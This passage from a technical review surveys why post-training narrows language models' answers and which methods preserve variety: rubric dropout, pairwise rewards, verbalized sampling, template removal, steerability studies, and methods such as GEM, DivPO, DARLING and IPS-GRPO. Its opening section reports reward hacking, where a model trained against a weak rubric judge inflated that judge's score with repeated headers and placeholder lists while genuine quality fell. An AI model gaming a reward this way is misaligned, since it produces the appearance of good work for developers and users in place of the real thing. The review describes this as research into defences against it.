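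*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a model adopting roughly that strategy. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and regularly had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the same responses on benchmarks not used in training. On medical questions, both judges' scores rose at first, but the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On scientific questions, the stronger judge's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak.

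By then the responses consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every response to the scientific questions reached the length limit. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the many criteria that recur across prompts. If thousands of rubrics include the criterion "well-organized", a model can get that credit every time by opening with a bulleted summary, whatever the summary contains.

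Their remedy is to ignore a random 30% to 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step, so that no shortcut earns a reward every time. All the responses in a group are scored on the same selection, which keeps their scores comparable. If two criteria are nearly the same, dropping each independently half the time still leaves at least one in place 75% of the time, so the researchers also tried dropping similar criteria together, which worked better.

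Dropping half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training by 2.0 points on medical questions and 7.0 on scientific ones. The model's token entropy on the scientific questions was also higher, at 0.35 compared with 0.30. Dropping criteria slowed the decline but didn't stop it, since the score on scientific questions still fell 16.4 points from its peak. The stronger judge also used rubrics, so its scores couldn't reveal the problem that Mahmoud and colleagues found when they removed the rubric.

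Other methods change the criteria themselves. *RubricArmor* (2026) simulates hacking and repairs the rubric before training begins. It notes that rubrics set before training have no protection against hacking, while developers who update rubrics during training can respond only to tricks the model has already used.

### Comparing responses with one another

A judge can also compare two of the model's responses directly, without a reference or an absolute score. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, an instruction-tuned model, to write short stories this way, using a frozen copy of the model as the judge. They relied on the idea that recognising the better of two stories is easier than writing a good one.

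For each prompt, the model writes eight stories, and the judge compares every pair on one criterion at a time, such as whether the plot is clear. A story's reward for that criterion is the share of the other seven that it beats. Training starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps. The newest gets half the weight and the older ones split the rest equally, so with five criteria each older one counts for 12.5%. The researchers chose 100 steps because, when they trained on one criterion alone, overall story quality peaked at about that point and then fell, even though the stories kept improving on that criterion.

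An unusual story has a better chance under pairwise comparison than under a reference, because it doesn't have to resemble an existing text. If the judge prefers a thief metaphor, it can beat seven river metaphors. But comparisons have a drawback when several answers are equally good. Suppose the judge finds eight metaphors almost equal but slightly and consistently prefers some over others. An absolute score would give them nearly the same reward. In pairwise comparison, the favourite beats all seven others and earns 1, while the least favoured earns 0. The win rates in a group always average one half, so good answers keep getting different rewards as long as the judge has any consistent preference among them.

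On FictionBench, a set of story prompts judged by GPT-5.2, the trained model beat its starting version in 73.9% of comparisons, while a model trained on a fixed rubric with absolute scores did so in 57.5%. In the fixed-rubric run, the reward rose almost to its maximum, but the stories didn't consistently improve. Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the new method's stories to the starting model's 70.5% of the time. They didn't compare the new method's stories with the fixed-rubric model's, so the claim that the new method is better than a fixed rubric depends on model judges.

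Most of the gain on FictionBench came from the pairwise comparisons. The win rate was 69.6% with pairwise rewards and all the criteria from the start, but 55.7% with absolute scores and criteria added gradually. On HealthBench, a set of health conversations, most of the gain came instead from adding criteria gradually. Motwani and colleagues suggest that a judge can score health criteria reliably without comparing responses, because many of the criteria concern something definite, such as whether a response lists a treatment's side effects.

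The method also preserved more of the model's uncertainty. At the end of training, token entropy was 93% of its starting value, compared with 73% for the fixed rubric, and the trained model's stories repeated phrases less often than the starting model's. The researchers credit the changing criteria, which give the model less time to settle on one formula. As with mathematics, however, a model with high token entropy can still repeat the same idea in different words, so these figures don't show whether the eight stories for one prompt had different plots.

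Motwani and colleagues give a mathematical reason to care about variety during training. Suppose the model writes two responses and keeps the one the judge prefers. They prove that the expected gain in quality over a single response equals

(average difference in quality between two responses) × (the judge's accuracy above chance)

with the judge's accuracy weighted towards pairs that differ most. If half of a model's stories have a quality of 0.8 and half 0.4, two random stories differ by 0.2 on average. A judge that picks the better story 75% of the time is 0.25 above chance, so choosing between two stories raises expected quality by 0.05, from 0.60 to 0.65. If every story has the same quality, even a perfect judge has nothing to choose between and the gain is zero. Variety of ideas matters here only when it leads to differences in quality, but a model that always writes the same story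 can't improve by this method at all.

### Questions with no settled answer

Some questions have a few serious answers and no agreement on which is right. One example is why several civilisations in the eastern Mediterranean collapsed within a few decades around 1200 BC. Suppose a model gives a 40% probability to drought as the main cause, 35% to invasion and 25% to the breakdown of trade. The most informative response would set out all three explanations and how well the evidence supports each.

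A verifier that accepts one final answer gives that response no reward. If the model's probabilities are also its chances of matching the reference, always answering "drought" earns it an average reward of 0.40. As in the coffee and tea example, spreading its answers in proportion to its beliefs would earn less (0.345). The highest reward therefore goes to a model that always gives the same answer and never mentions its doubts. That model sounds equally sure whether its leading explanation has a probability of 40% or 99%.

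Kalai and colleagues made a closely related argument about factual errors in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). When a test gives one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing never scores worse than declining to answer. Taking points away for wrong answers can make declining the better choice. With a one-point penalty, naming drought earns 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20 on average, compared with zero for declining. But a model that declines also leaves out everything it knows about the three explanations.

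A developer could instead ask the model for its probabilities and score them. One common rule starts from 1 and subtracts the squared error on each option. With the probabilities above, the model's expected score is 0.345 if it reports them as they are, 0.333 if it rates all three options equally likely, and −0.20 if it gives drought a probability of 1. Truthful reporting earns the highest expected score only if someone eventually learns the right answer, as with weather forecasts. For the Bronze Age collapse, the reference answer would be only its writer's opinion, and training would teach the model to predict that opinion.

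Rubrics can reward a response that covers several views. With one criterion for each explanation, a response that sets out all three would earn full marks, while a well-argued case for drought alone would earn a third. But a response that lists the three explanations without weighing them would also earn full marks, and adding a far-fetched fourth would not lower its score unless another criterion penalised that. The developer could add a criterion for saying which explanation has the most support, but whoever writes it would have to decide how strong the evidence for each explanation is, and historians still disagree about that.

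## Whether the missing answers can be recovered

A model that always answers "drought" when someone asks why the Bronze Age civilisations collapsed may still be able to make a good case for invasion. A user who knows to ask for that case then loses little. Training has done more serious damage if the model can't make the case even when asked. Researchers usually measure diversity by sending the model the same neutral prompt many times and comparing the responses, which doesn't show whether it could give the missing answers on request.

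Dierking and colleagues distinguish default collapse, where a model's answers to neutral prompts concentrate on one perspective, from steerability loss, where the model gets worse at adopting another perspective on request. A model can have a very narrow default and still be fully steerable.

Users can also ask for variety without naming an alternative, for example by requesting five different explanations. This is useful because people often don't know what the alternatives are. Someone who has never heard that trade might have broken down around 1200 BC can't ask for that explanation by name.

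### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues proposed a prompting method called **verbalized sampling** alongside their account of typicality bias, raters' tendency to prefer familiar text. The prompt is an instruction to write five responses to each request, each with a numerical probability. The responses are to be sampled at random from either the full distribution or its tails, where each should have a probability below 0.10. The user then makes an ordinary request, such as for a short story about a bear.

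The idea is that a trained model gives the most typical response to any request. For "tell me a joke about coffee", that is a single well-worn joke, but a typical response to a request for a distribution of jokes contains several. In one test, Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name US states and give each a probability. Averaged over ten trials, the probabilities were close to how often each state appears in RedPajama, a public collection of pretraining text. When asked directly for a state, the model kept naming the same few, such as California and Texas.

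On poems, stories and jokes, verbalized sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity in meaning as direct prompting. One test measured the diversity of poems from the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 after each stage of post-training. The base model's poems scored 45.4%. With direct prompts, the score fell to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. With verbalized sampling, it was around 30% after every stage. After DPO, the model kept 66.8% of the base model's diversity with verbalized sampling and 23.8% with direct prompts.

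DPO halved the variety of the poems the model wrote by default but hardly affected the variety it could produce on request. The loss at SFT was harder to reverse, since a third of the base model's diversity was still missing. Some of that third may have been broken text not worth recovering. The score also measures only how much the poems differ, not whether the model recovered the kinds of poem that training had suppressed.

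The extra variety was useful in at least one application. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write 1,000 mathematics problems each, then fine-tuned three small models on them. Without this training, the small models averaged 32.8% on three mathematics benchmarks. Training on problems from direct prompts lowered the average to 30.6%, while training on problems from verbalized sampling raised it to 36.1%.

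The standard prompt lowered the quality of creative writing, as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but larger models lost less quality than smaller ones. The larger models also gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones. The quality of their writing improved when the prompt asked for reasoning first or spread the responses over several turns.

### The list or the probabilities

A model that writes five jokes in one response can avoid repeating itself, because the earlier jokes are part of the text it is continuing. Separate samples have no such protection. Simply asking for five jokes should therefore help, even without probabilities. Zhang and colleagues tested this by having people rate how different pairs of responses were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

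| Task | One at a time | Five at once | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Asking for a list accounted for 93% of the improvement for jokes, 35% for poems and 6% for stories. Something else in the prompt evidently mattered for poems and stories, possibly the probabilities or the instruction to sample at random.

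*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found less reason to ask for probabilities. It left verbalized sampling out of its main experiments because the method did no better than asking a model for all the answers it could think of, and sometimes did worse. On simple questions with many valid answers, the models covered these shares of the answers when they could list up to 100:

| Request | Llama 8B | GPT-4o |
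|---|---|---|
| All answers, in the user's prompt | 92.4% | 92.8% |
| All answers with probabilities, in the user's prompt | 93.8% | 87.2% |
| All answers, in the system prompt | 83.0% | 76.3% |
| Original verbalized sampling, in the system prompt | 89.3% | 77.6% |

The original method was 15 points behind the simplest request on GPT-4o. But a plain request in the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) did no better than the original method, so the position of the instruction probably explains most of the gap. When the position was the same, probabilities helped in three of the four comparisons and hurt in the other.

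This conflicts with Zhang and colleagues' finding that their method covered more answers than plain lists on questions of the same kind, such as "Name a US state". The difference might be due to procedure: their models wrote 20 answers at a time until they had 100, so separate lists could repeat one another, which is less of a problem in one long list. Both results come from simple questions, so they are weak evidence about poems and stories, where the human raters saw the clearest benefit from the full prompt. If plain lists do work just as well, that is still evidence that the model can produce the missing answers.

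### Raising the temperature

Raising the temperature narrows the odds between likely and unlikely tokens. At temperature T, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results. If the odds between two one-word answers are 999:1 at a temperature of 1, they fall to about 32:1 at 2 and 10:1 at 3.

In theory, raising the temperature can exactly reverse the effect of typicality bias on one-word answers. The bias raises the starting model's probabilities to the power 1 + α/β, so a temperature of 1 + α/β cancels it. Suppose α and β are both 0.1 in the example of planets with no moons. The optimal model answers Venus 90% of the time, Mercury 10% and Mars, the wrong answer, 0.02%. A temperature of 2 changes these to 74%, 25% and 1%. This restores the original 3:1 ratio of Venus to Mercury but makes the wrong answer about 60 times as common, because the higher temperature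 also weakens the effect of the reward for correct answers.

These errors add up in longer text. If every token has a 1% chance of being a mistake, only 37% of 100-token responses contain no mistakes. A temperature high enough to bring back a rare idea can therefore also cause mistakes in the sentences that express it.

Temperature and verbalized sampling can work together. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash at temperatures from 0.4 to 1.4, and found that verbalized sampling gave a better balance of diversity and quality than direct prompts or plain lists. A list can introduce a different idea without making every word less predictable, which probably explains much of its advantage.

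### The effect of the chat template

Software usually wraps a request to a chat model in a chat template, a set of markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, compared this format with the bare instruction in five small post-trained models on nine tasks. Removing the template made the responses more diverse in 41 of the 45 comparisons. For one set of short stories, the diversity score of Llama 3 8B's completions doubled from 0.19 to 0.38. When the researchers asked for 1,024 random news headlines, those generated with the template were mostly science news, while those generated without it also covered sport, health and politics.

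The drop in diversity doesn't seem to depend on the exact markers around the request. Diversity stayed low when the researchers replaced them with meaningless ones, and plain labels for the user and assistant still reduced it. The model's weights stayed the same while the text around the request changed, so the model must still have been able to produce the more varied responses.

However, removing the template makes some responses worse. Yun and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on chat data, then tested it with and without the template. Without it, accuracy fell from 39% to 24% on GSM8K's school mathematics problems and from 31% to 16% on following precise instructions, although the score on short programming problems rose from 16% to 30%. On general requests, a reward model picked the best of up to 32 responses, and the template gave better results at every number of responses. The extra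 variety therefore didn't make up for the lower quality.

Some of that loss may come from using the model in a format it hadn't trained on. Yun and colleagues trained another copy on bare instructions from the start. It did slightly better than the templated model at mathematics and following precise instructions, and gave more diverse answers on eight of the nine tasks. But on the two short-story tasks, its gains in diversity were only 18% and 31% of those from removing the template after training. Removing a template after training may therefore work partly by moving the model away from its trained behaviour, both good and bad.

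They also tried keeping the template and telling the model to be creative. For travel recommendations, this worked about as well as removing the template, but it did little for stories and reduced the variety of book recommendations by more than half. These results are compatible with those for verbalized sampling. A model told to be creative still writes each response separately, and it may produce one creative answer most often, just as it does with ordinary answers. A request for five answers prompts it to go beyond the first.

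People who run open models can change the template, but users of a commercial chatbot usually can't, so asking for a list is more practical for them.

### Turning off reasoning

Karouzos and colleagues are more pessimistic, concluding that developers can't fix the loss of diversity "at inference time alone", meaning without further training. Their main evidence comes from the Olmo 3 Think models, which normally reason before answering. They inserted an empty block of reasoning so that the models would answer at once, and report that this restored no diversity on any task.

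Their detailed results are less uniform. For five of the 15 tasks, the table shows diversity in meaning and how often a judge preferred the Think model's output to a reference summary or, for stories and contested topics, to the base model's response.

| Task | Base | Think | Think without reasoning | Win rate with / without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 | 38% / 13% |
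| News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 | 98% / 50% |
| News summaries (XSum) | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.167 | 96% / 74% |
| Stories | 0.540 | 0.199 | 0.245 | 97% / 93% |
| Contested topics (PRISM) | 0.408 | 0.091 | 0.102 | 94% / 89% |

Turning off reasoning restored 84% of the lost diversity on the Reddit posts and 69% on CNN/DailyMail. But the summaries became much worse, and the Reddit ones became more repetitive in wording, so much of this variety probably had little value. Across the 12 tasks other than summarising, average diversity stayed at 0.118. This is good evidence that reasoning before answering doesn't cause most of the narrowing, and that switching it off is not a useful remedy.

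It doesn't support the broader conclusion, because the researchers tried only one remedy on the trained models, turning off reasoning. They raised the temperature only for the base model, and they cite a 2025 paper by Verine and colleagues for the claim that temperature can't reverse the loss. They also didn't ask the models for lists or remove the chat template. In every test, they sampled 16 separate responses to the same prompt, which measures a model's default behavior.

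The broad claim conflicts with the Tülu 3 result, where changing only the prompt nearly tripled the diversity of poems after DPO. Both could be true if "fix" means restoring all of the base model's diversity, since verbalized sampling recovered only two thirds of it. The measurements themselves are compatible, because Olmo 3 can give a very narrow range of answers by default and still give varied answers to someone who asks for several.

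### Training a model to take one side

Dierking and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that training can also reduce what a model does when asked. They used CDEval, a set of everyday dilemmas that each offer two reasonable actions, one for each side of a cultural value such as individualism versus collectivism. For each of six values, they trained two copies of a model, one towards each side. They used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, and also tried DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama 3.1.

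After each stretch of training, the models received new questions in a neutral form, followed by an instruction to answer according to a particular value. A question counted as steerable only if the model chose the matching action for both sides, so a model that always chose the side it had trained on would score zero, not 50%.

Under SFT, the models began choosing the trained side by default on nearly all new questions early in the first pass through the data. Steerability started high and declined more gradually, including on questions about work and family, which the researchers had kept out of training. With DPO and RLHF, a weaker KL penalty led to a greater loss of steerability. When steering failed, the models chose the trained side regardless of which side they were prompted to take.

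Steering might fail because a model resists the instruction or because it can't identify which action fits the requested value. To find out, the researchers described one side of a value and asked the models which of the two actions expressed it. The models' ability to answer declined at a similar rate to their steerability, and they also failed to identify the right action on most of the questions where steering failed. In fewer cases, a model identified the right action but still didn't choose it.

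Two other results suggest that the models had not lost this knowledge. Some models that would no longer choose the opposing action could still argue for it in their own words, although further training weakened this ability too. The researchers also took the final Llama 3.1 models, whose steerability and recognition scores were both near zero, and trained them only on recognition questions. After a few updates, both scores rose above 90% on new questions, and the models mostly kept their trained defaults.

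The quick recovery suggests that the models still had most of the relevant knowledge. They may have learned to pick a certain kind of answer from any pair, whatever the question. Dierking and colleagues caution that the recognition and steering prompts had similar wording, so some of the improvement may have come from practising a closely related task. The recovery also required more training, which an ordinary user can't provide.

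The training was deliberately one-sided, and the researchers say it isn't meant to represent deployed models, whose post-training combines many goals. Before the experiment, GPT-4.1 mini had already been through OpenAI's ordinary post-training and was still highly steerable towards both sides. So ordinary post-training doesn't have to cause this kind of loss, at least on simple choices between two actions. The results don't conflict with those for verbalized sampling, which come from ordinarily trained models asked for variety rather than for a particular view.

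Recognition training restores what a model can do on request but leaves its default narrow. For the default, Dierking and colleagues propose **stance-distribution matching**. A developer chooses how often each perspective should appear, and training penalises the model for departing from that mix. One judge model decides which prompts raise the issue, and another rates the stance of each response. If λ is the weight of this penalty and β the weight of the usual KL penalty, the optimal share of each perspective is proportional to

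p^(β/(β+λ)) × q^(λ/(β+λ))

where p is its share under ordinary RLHF and q is its target share. In the earlier example where 55% of raters preferred coffee to tea, a model trained with β at 0.05 suggested coffee 98% of the time. With an even target, the share falls to 88% if λ is 0.05 and to 60% if λ is 0.45.

The penalty changes only how often each perspective appears. Within a perspective, the optimal responses are the same as under RLHF, so a model could still recommend tea in the same words every time. The practical version also pools stances across prompts, so a model could meet an even target by always suggesting coffee in the morning and tea in the afternoon. In two preliminary tests on Llama 3 8B, the method moved the mix of stances on one value closer to its target while the model learned to favour one side of another value. Dierking and colleagues leave open whether the method also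 preserves steerability.

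## Training methods that keep several good answers

Dierking and colleagues' penalty requires a developer to decide in advance which perspectives matter and how often each should appear. A developer can do this for a familiar dispute, but nobody could list all the good metaphors about time. Other researchers have tried to preserve variety without such a list by changing how a model learns from demonstrations, which preference pairs it trains on, how its answers are rewarded, or what counts as ideal under the training objective.

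### Gentler imitation

Li, Chen and colleagues designed GEM (Game-theoretic Entropy Maximization) to replace the usual SFT loss, which has no natural stopping point. In its simplest form, GEM moves probability to the demonstrated token only from the model's most likely token, and it stops once the demonstrated token is the most likely.

Suppose a model asked to name a planet with no moons answers Venus 30% of the time, Mercury 10%, and Mars, which is wrong, 60%. If the demonstration answer is Venus, each GEM training step lowers the logit for Mars and raises the one for Venus by the same amount. Training stops when the two are equally likely, at about 45% each, with Mercury at 10.5%. GEM keeps Mercury as a possible answer even though no demonstration mentioned it, but it also keeps Mars, because it doesn't check whether the alternatives are right. Always taking the most likely answer will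 now give Venus, but sampling will give the wrong planet almost half the time.

The version for real training is smoother. It lowers the logits of all the other tokens, but lowers likely ones more and unlikely ones less than the usual loss does. With the setting that Li, Chen and colleagues used, Mercury's logit would fall by 0.05 in the first step instead of 0.10, and Mars's by 0.69 instead of 0.60. They prove that an ideally trained model would give each answer with a probability proportional to its frequency in the data raised to a power, here 0.7. With three demonstrations of Venus for every one of Mercury, it would answer Venus 68% of the time and Mercury 32%, instead of 75% and 25%. But as Mercury's share of the data approaches zero, so does its share of the ideal model's answers. GEM therefore only slows the disappearance of answers that are missing from the demonstrations, and developers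 still have to stop training in time.

The researchers compared GEM with the usual loss by training Llama 3.1 8B on responses from GPT-4 and several Llama 2 models. The model's entropy was 0.76 with GEM and 0.42 with the usual loss. Single answers were about equally good, with win rates of 24.9% and 24.5% in chat and pass rates of 32.6% and 32.7% on HumanEval's programming problems. GEM did better when the model had many tries. The share of HumanEval problems solved within 100 tries (pass@100) rose from 75.5% to 82.5%, and when a reward model picked the best of 32 chat responses, the win rate against GPT-4 was 3.1 points higher. GEM needs almost the same memory and computing time as the usual loss.

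It is less clear how many new ideas the chat responses contained, because the researchers measured diversity by overlap in wording, and the scores differed by only a few points out of 100. Later training could also undo the benefit. In the Olmo 3 Instruct line, DPO removed nearly all the diversity that a second round of SFT had restored.

### Preferring the rarer good response

*Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) introduces DivPO, which keeps the DPO training rule but changes how it selects preference pairs. The model writes several responses to a prompt, and a reward model scores them. DivPO chooses the response that differs most from the others among those scoring above a threshold, and rejects the one that differs least among those scoring below it. A developer would ordinarily pair the highest-scoring response with the lowest.

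Suppose four of eight metaphors pass the threshold. Three compare the subject to a river and score 0.90, 0.88 and 0.86, and one compares it to a thief and scores 0.80. Ordinary selection would teach the model to prefer a river, while DivPO teaches it to prefer the thief. Training can therefore no longer amplify small differences in score among good responses. The choice of threshold becomes important instead, because unusual but poor responses will pass if it is too low, and only the responses the reward model scores highest will pass if it is too high.

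DivPO requires several scored samples per prompt but no new training machinery. It also needs a measure of how much the samples differ, and a poor measure can reward the wrong trait, as when DivPO favoured shorter stories in Deshpande and colleagues' test.

### Multiplying quality by difference

Reinforcement learning can reward variety as well as quality. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes DARLING, a method developed at Meta's research laboratory. The model writes eight responses to each prompt, and a classifier compares every pair to identify which responses have essentially the same meaning. Each response's reward is its quality score multiplied by its diversity, which is the share of the other seven responses that differ from it.

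If five of the eight metaphors are rivers, each river differs from three of its seven peers. A river with a quality of 0.8 therefore gets 0.8 × 3/7, or about 0.34. If only one metaphor is a thief, it differs from all seven peers, so with the same quality it gets the full 0.8. A unique but poor metaphor with a quality of 0.4 would get 0.4, which is more than the good river gets, so multiplying the two scores doesn't guarantee that quality comes first.

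Li, Zhang and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 prompts from real conversations. They counted distinct answers with NoveltyBench and had GPT-4o judge quality:

| Training | Distinct answers out of 10 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 5.28 | 31.9 | 7.1 |
| GRPO, quality only | 2.08 | 48.7 | 61.1 |
| GRPO without rescaling | 2.28 | 52.6 | 68.1 |
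| DivPO | 4.34 | 43.5 | 54.4 |
| DARLING with rescaling | 3.35 | 51.6 | 69.7 |
| DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2 | 68.8 |

Ordinary GRPO improved quality greatly but removed more than half of the distinct answers. DivPO kept most of them but improved quality less. DARLING kept them all and scored highest on AlpacaEval 2. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, DARLING raised the number of distinct answers from 2.95 to 4.26, while GRPO lowered it to 2.31.

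Part of DARLING's lead in quality comes from leaving out a step in GRPO, which normally divides the scores in each group by their standard deviation. If a reward model gives eight metaphors nearly equal scores, the standard deviation is tiny, and dividing by it turns trivial gaps into large ones. Removing this step from ordinary GRPO closes more than half of the quality gap with DARLING on AlpacaEval 2 and nearly all of it on creative writing. The change hardly improves GRPO's diversity, so most of DARLING's extra variety comes from its classifier.

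On competition mathematics, a checker supplied the quality score and the classifier judged whether two solutions used different methods. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base and averaged the results over four benchmarks. Compared with GRPO, DARLING raised pass@1 from 23.4% to 26.9% and pass@128 from 53.4% to 61.0%. A reward for variety can therefore help a model find right answers, presumably because the model keeps using approaches that it would have dropped under plain GRPO. DARLING also requires training a classifier and running it on every pair of solutions.

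### Changing what counts as ideal

GX-Chen and colleagues' method, MARA, adjusts rewards so that the ideal model gives every good response equally often. It adds more reward to good responses that were rarer in the starting model, but the additions are small. With β at 0.1, MARA would add only 0.69 to the reward for Mercury even if the starting model had been 999 times as likely to answer Venus. MARA adds almost no computation because it uses the starting model's probability for each response, which training with a KL penalty already computes.

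However, MARA equalises the probabilities of texts, while users care about ideas. Suppose a model can phrase a river metaphor in 100 good ways and a thief metaphor in 10. If all 110 texts were equally likely, the model would still produce the river metaphor 91% of the time.

IPS-GRPO, by Sinha and colleagues, works on answers instead. It divides each answer's reward by that answer's share of the group, so common answers get less reward per copy. Suppose a model answers the planet question eight times, giving Venus five times, Mercury once and Mars twice. Each right answer would ordinarily get a reward of 1. Venus has a share of 5/8, so each copy gets 1 ÷ 5/8 = 1.6. Mercury gets 1 ÷ 1/8 = 8, and Mars, which is wrong, still gets 0. GRPO then subtracts the group's average, which is 2. The table shows the result, with DARLING's for comparison. Only the relative sizes within a row matter, because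 the rows use different scales.

| Method | Each of five Venus answers | The one Mercury answer | Each of two Mars answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +0.25 | +0.25 | −0.75 |
| DARLING | +0.04 | +0.61 | −0.39 |
| IPS-GRPO | −0.40 | +6.00 | −2.00 |
| IPS-GRPO, scores capped at 5 | −0.03 | +3.38 | −1.63 |

IPS-GRPO makes Venus slightly less likely even though Venus is right. The average scaled reward equals the number of different right answers in the group, so when there are two, each becomes more likely while its share of the group is below half and less likely once its share is above half. If a question has only one right answer, that answer scores above the average until it fills the group. After GRPO's usual rescaling, the update is then the same as without IPS, so the method does not reduce reliability when the checker is accurate. But if the checker wrongly accepts a rare answer, that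 answer gets the largest reward in the group.

In the ideal outcome, each answer's probability is proportional to its reward. This favors high-reward answers much less strongly than the usual objective does. An answer with a reward of 0.5 would be half as likely as one with a reward of 1, whereas ordinary training with β at 0.1 would multiply the odds in favor of the better answer by about 150. The drawback is that the probabilities of bad answers can add up. A hundred bad answers with a reward of 0.01 each would together be as likely as one answer with a reward of 1.

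In Sinha and colleagues' experiment, training Gemma 3 4B with IPS-GRPO instead of GRPO raised the share of valid solutions it found from 16% to 44% on puzzles about cause and effect, from 32% to 90% on reconstructing 3D shapes, and from 10% to 61% on logical expressions. These scores don't show how often the model gave invalid answers. The researchers also used IPS in a small chemistry model that designs drug-like molecules. On one task with a high quality threshold, it found 1,580 acceptable molecules instead of 418 within the same budget, so the variety on that task didn't come from lowering standards.

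Counting shares takes almost no computation, but a small group gives a poor estimate of how common an answer is. The researchers therefore set a minimum for the estimated share. A minimum of 0.2 caps the scaled reward at 5, and with groups of eight it raised the proportion of cause-and-effect solutions that the model found from 27.5% to 42%. With groups of four, the model found only 17.6%, hardly better than with ordinary GRPO. The 44% in the main results came from the best of 15 combinations of group size and minimum share.

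The method has a more basic problem with open-ended text. Eight metaphors will nearly always be worded differently, so each has a share of 1/8. Every reward is then multiplied by eight, which leaves their relative sizes unchanged, so the method has no effect. To use it on metaphors, a developer would need something like DARLING's classifier to decide which ones express the same idea.

A third option is to change the divergence in the training objective. *Beyond Mode Collapse*, for example, uses an approximation of forward KL. This change helps most when a model can't match its target exactly, but it can also preserve mistakes, as it did in Dymetman's toy experiment. Li, Chen and colleagues add that forward and reverse KL lead to different ideal models once the objective includes an entropy bonus.

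Aiming for varied answers doesn't guarantee that training will produce them. Models trained with FlowRL, which aims to match a distribution of answers set by the rewards, found 13%, 27% and 11% of the solutions in Sinha and colleagues' three kinds of puzzle, about the same as models trained with GRPO. Sinha and colleagues designed a method that competes with FlowRL, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

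### Training a second model to write hints

All of these methods make the responses they reward more common. In *Creative Priming*, Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) argue that this is self-defeating when the aim is novelty, because a response stops being new once the model learns to repeat it. They leave the responding model unchanged and train a second model to write a short hint, or primer, for each prompt.

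During training, the second model writes eight primers for a prompt, and the first writes eight responses to each. A primer earns a high reward if its responses are good and differ from one another and from the responses to other primers. In one version, the reward also depends on how far the responses are from the original model's usual answers. For a prompt about a time traveller's first impression of a new era, one primer suggested describing an object that shouldn't exist in that era, and the response described an obsidian tablet with strands of metal in its cracks.

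Albalak and colleagues used Qwen3-8B for both models and sampled 64 responses to each NoveltyBench prompt. The last column of the table counts distinct good responses that were unlike any of 64 answers from the original model, so the original model scores zero by definition.

| Method | Distinct answers out of 64 | Quality out of 100 | Distinct, good and unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 18.1 | 90.5 | 0 |
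| Untrained primer | 20.0 | 91.7 | 4.5 |
| DARLING | 20.5 | 93.6 | 1.8 |
| DARLING, rewarded for unusual answers | 28.1 | 88.4 | 16.4 |
| Trained primer | 39.5 | 88.2 | 16.1 |
| Trained primer, rewarded for unusual answers | 45.3 | 85.7 | 22.8 |

The trained primer more than doubled the number of distinct answers but lowered quality by 2 to 5 points. One of the judge's standard quality criteria was surprise, which may have hidden some of the loss. The primers also worked with models they had not trained alongside. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 2.8 distinct answers to 28.5 out of 64, and its quality score rose from 90.2 to 94.3. Only Sonnet's prompts had changed, so it could evidently already produce those answers. The method requires an extra piece of writing before every response.

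DARLING's weak result here is more consistent with the Meta result than it appears. In the Meta experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, DARLING also only kept the starting model's variety, and its advantage was over quality-only GRPO, which Albalak and colleagues leave out of their main comparison. They also describe GRPO with the rescaling step that DARLING's designers had removed. Restoring that step in the Meta experiments reduced the number of distinct answers from 5.49 to 3.35.

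### Rewarding novelty in research proposals

A developer who wants new ideas can directly reward a model for distance from existing work. In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science*, Kargupta, Cucerzan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 base models to write research proposals from only the title of a project funded by the US National Science Foundation. The model takes up to five steps. At each step, it can search for papers, stage a debate between simulated researchers, challenge an assumption, write, or stop. For each of the first three actions, it also chooses how far to depart from convention.

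GPT-4.1 scored each finished proposal for its distance from earlier work, feasibility and relevance, and the average of the three scores was the reward. For evaluation, the researchers compared the proposals with reference proposals that GPT-5.1 had reconstructed from each funded project's later work. A separate model predicted which of the two would attract more citations, and GPT-5.1 judged which was more original. Before training, the 8-billion-parameter model won 0.5% of the citation comparisons and 2.5% of the originality comparisons. The trained system won 30% and 56%, respectively.

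They then tried rewarding the steps as well as the result. A step scored well if it opened a new direction and contributed to the final proposal. This reward made up half of the total:

| Reward | Wins on predicted citations | Wins on originality | Effective kinds of research idea (out of 7) | Effective kinds of contribution (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final proposal only | 29.9% | 56.3% | 6.6 | 3.0 |
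| Steps and final proposal | 26.2% | 61.6% | 6.0 | 2.5 |

After this training, individual proposals became more original, but the collection as a whole covered fewer kinds of idea and had lower predicted impact. The system may have settled on one reliable way to look original, since its proposals challenged assumptions more often. For a project on video lectures, it proposed planting errors for students to find. Kargupta and colleagues considered the idea distinctive but found unverifiable claims in the proposal.

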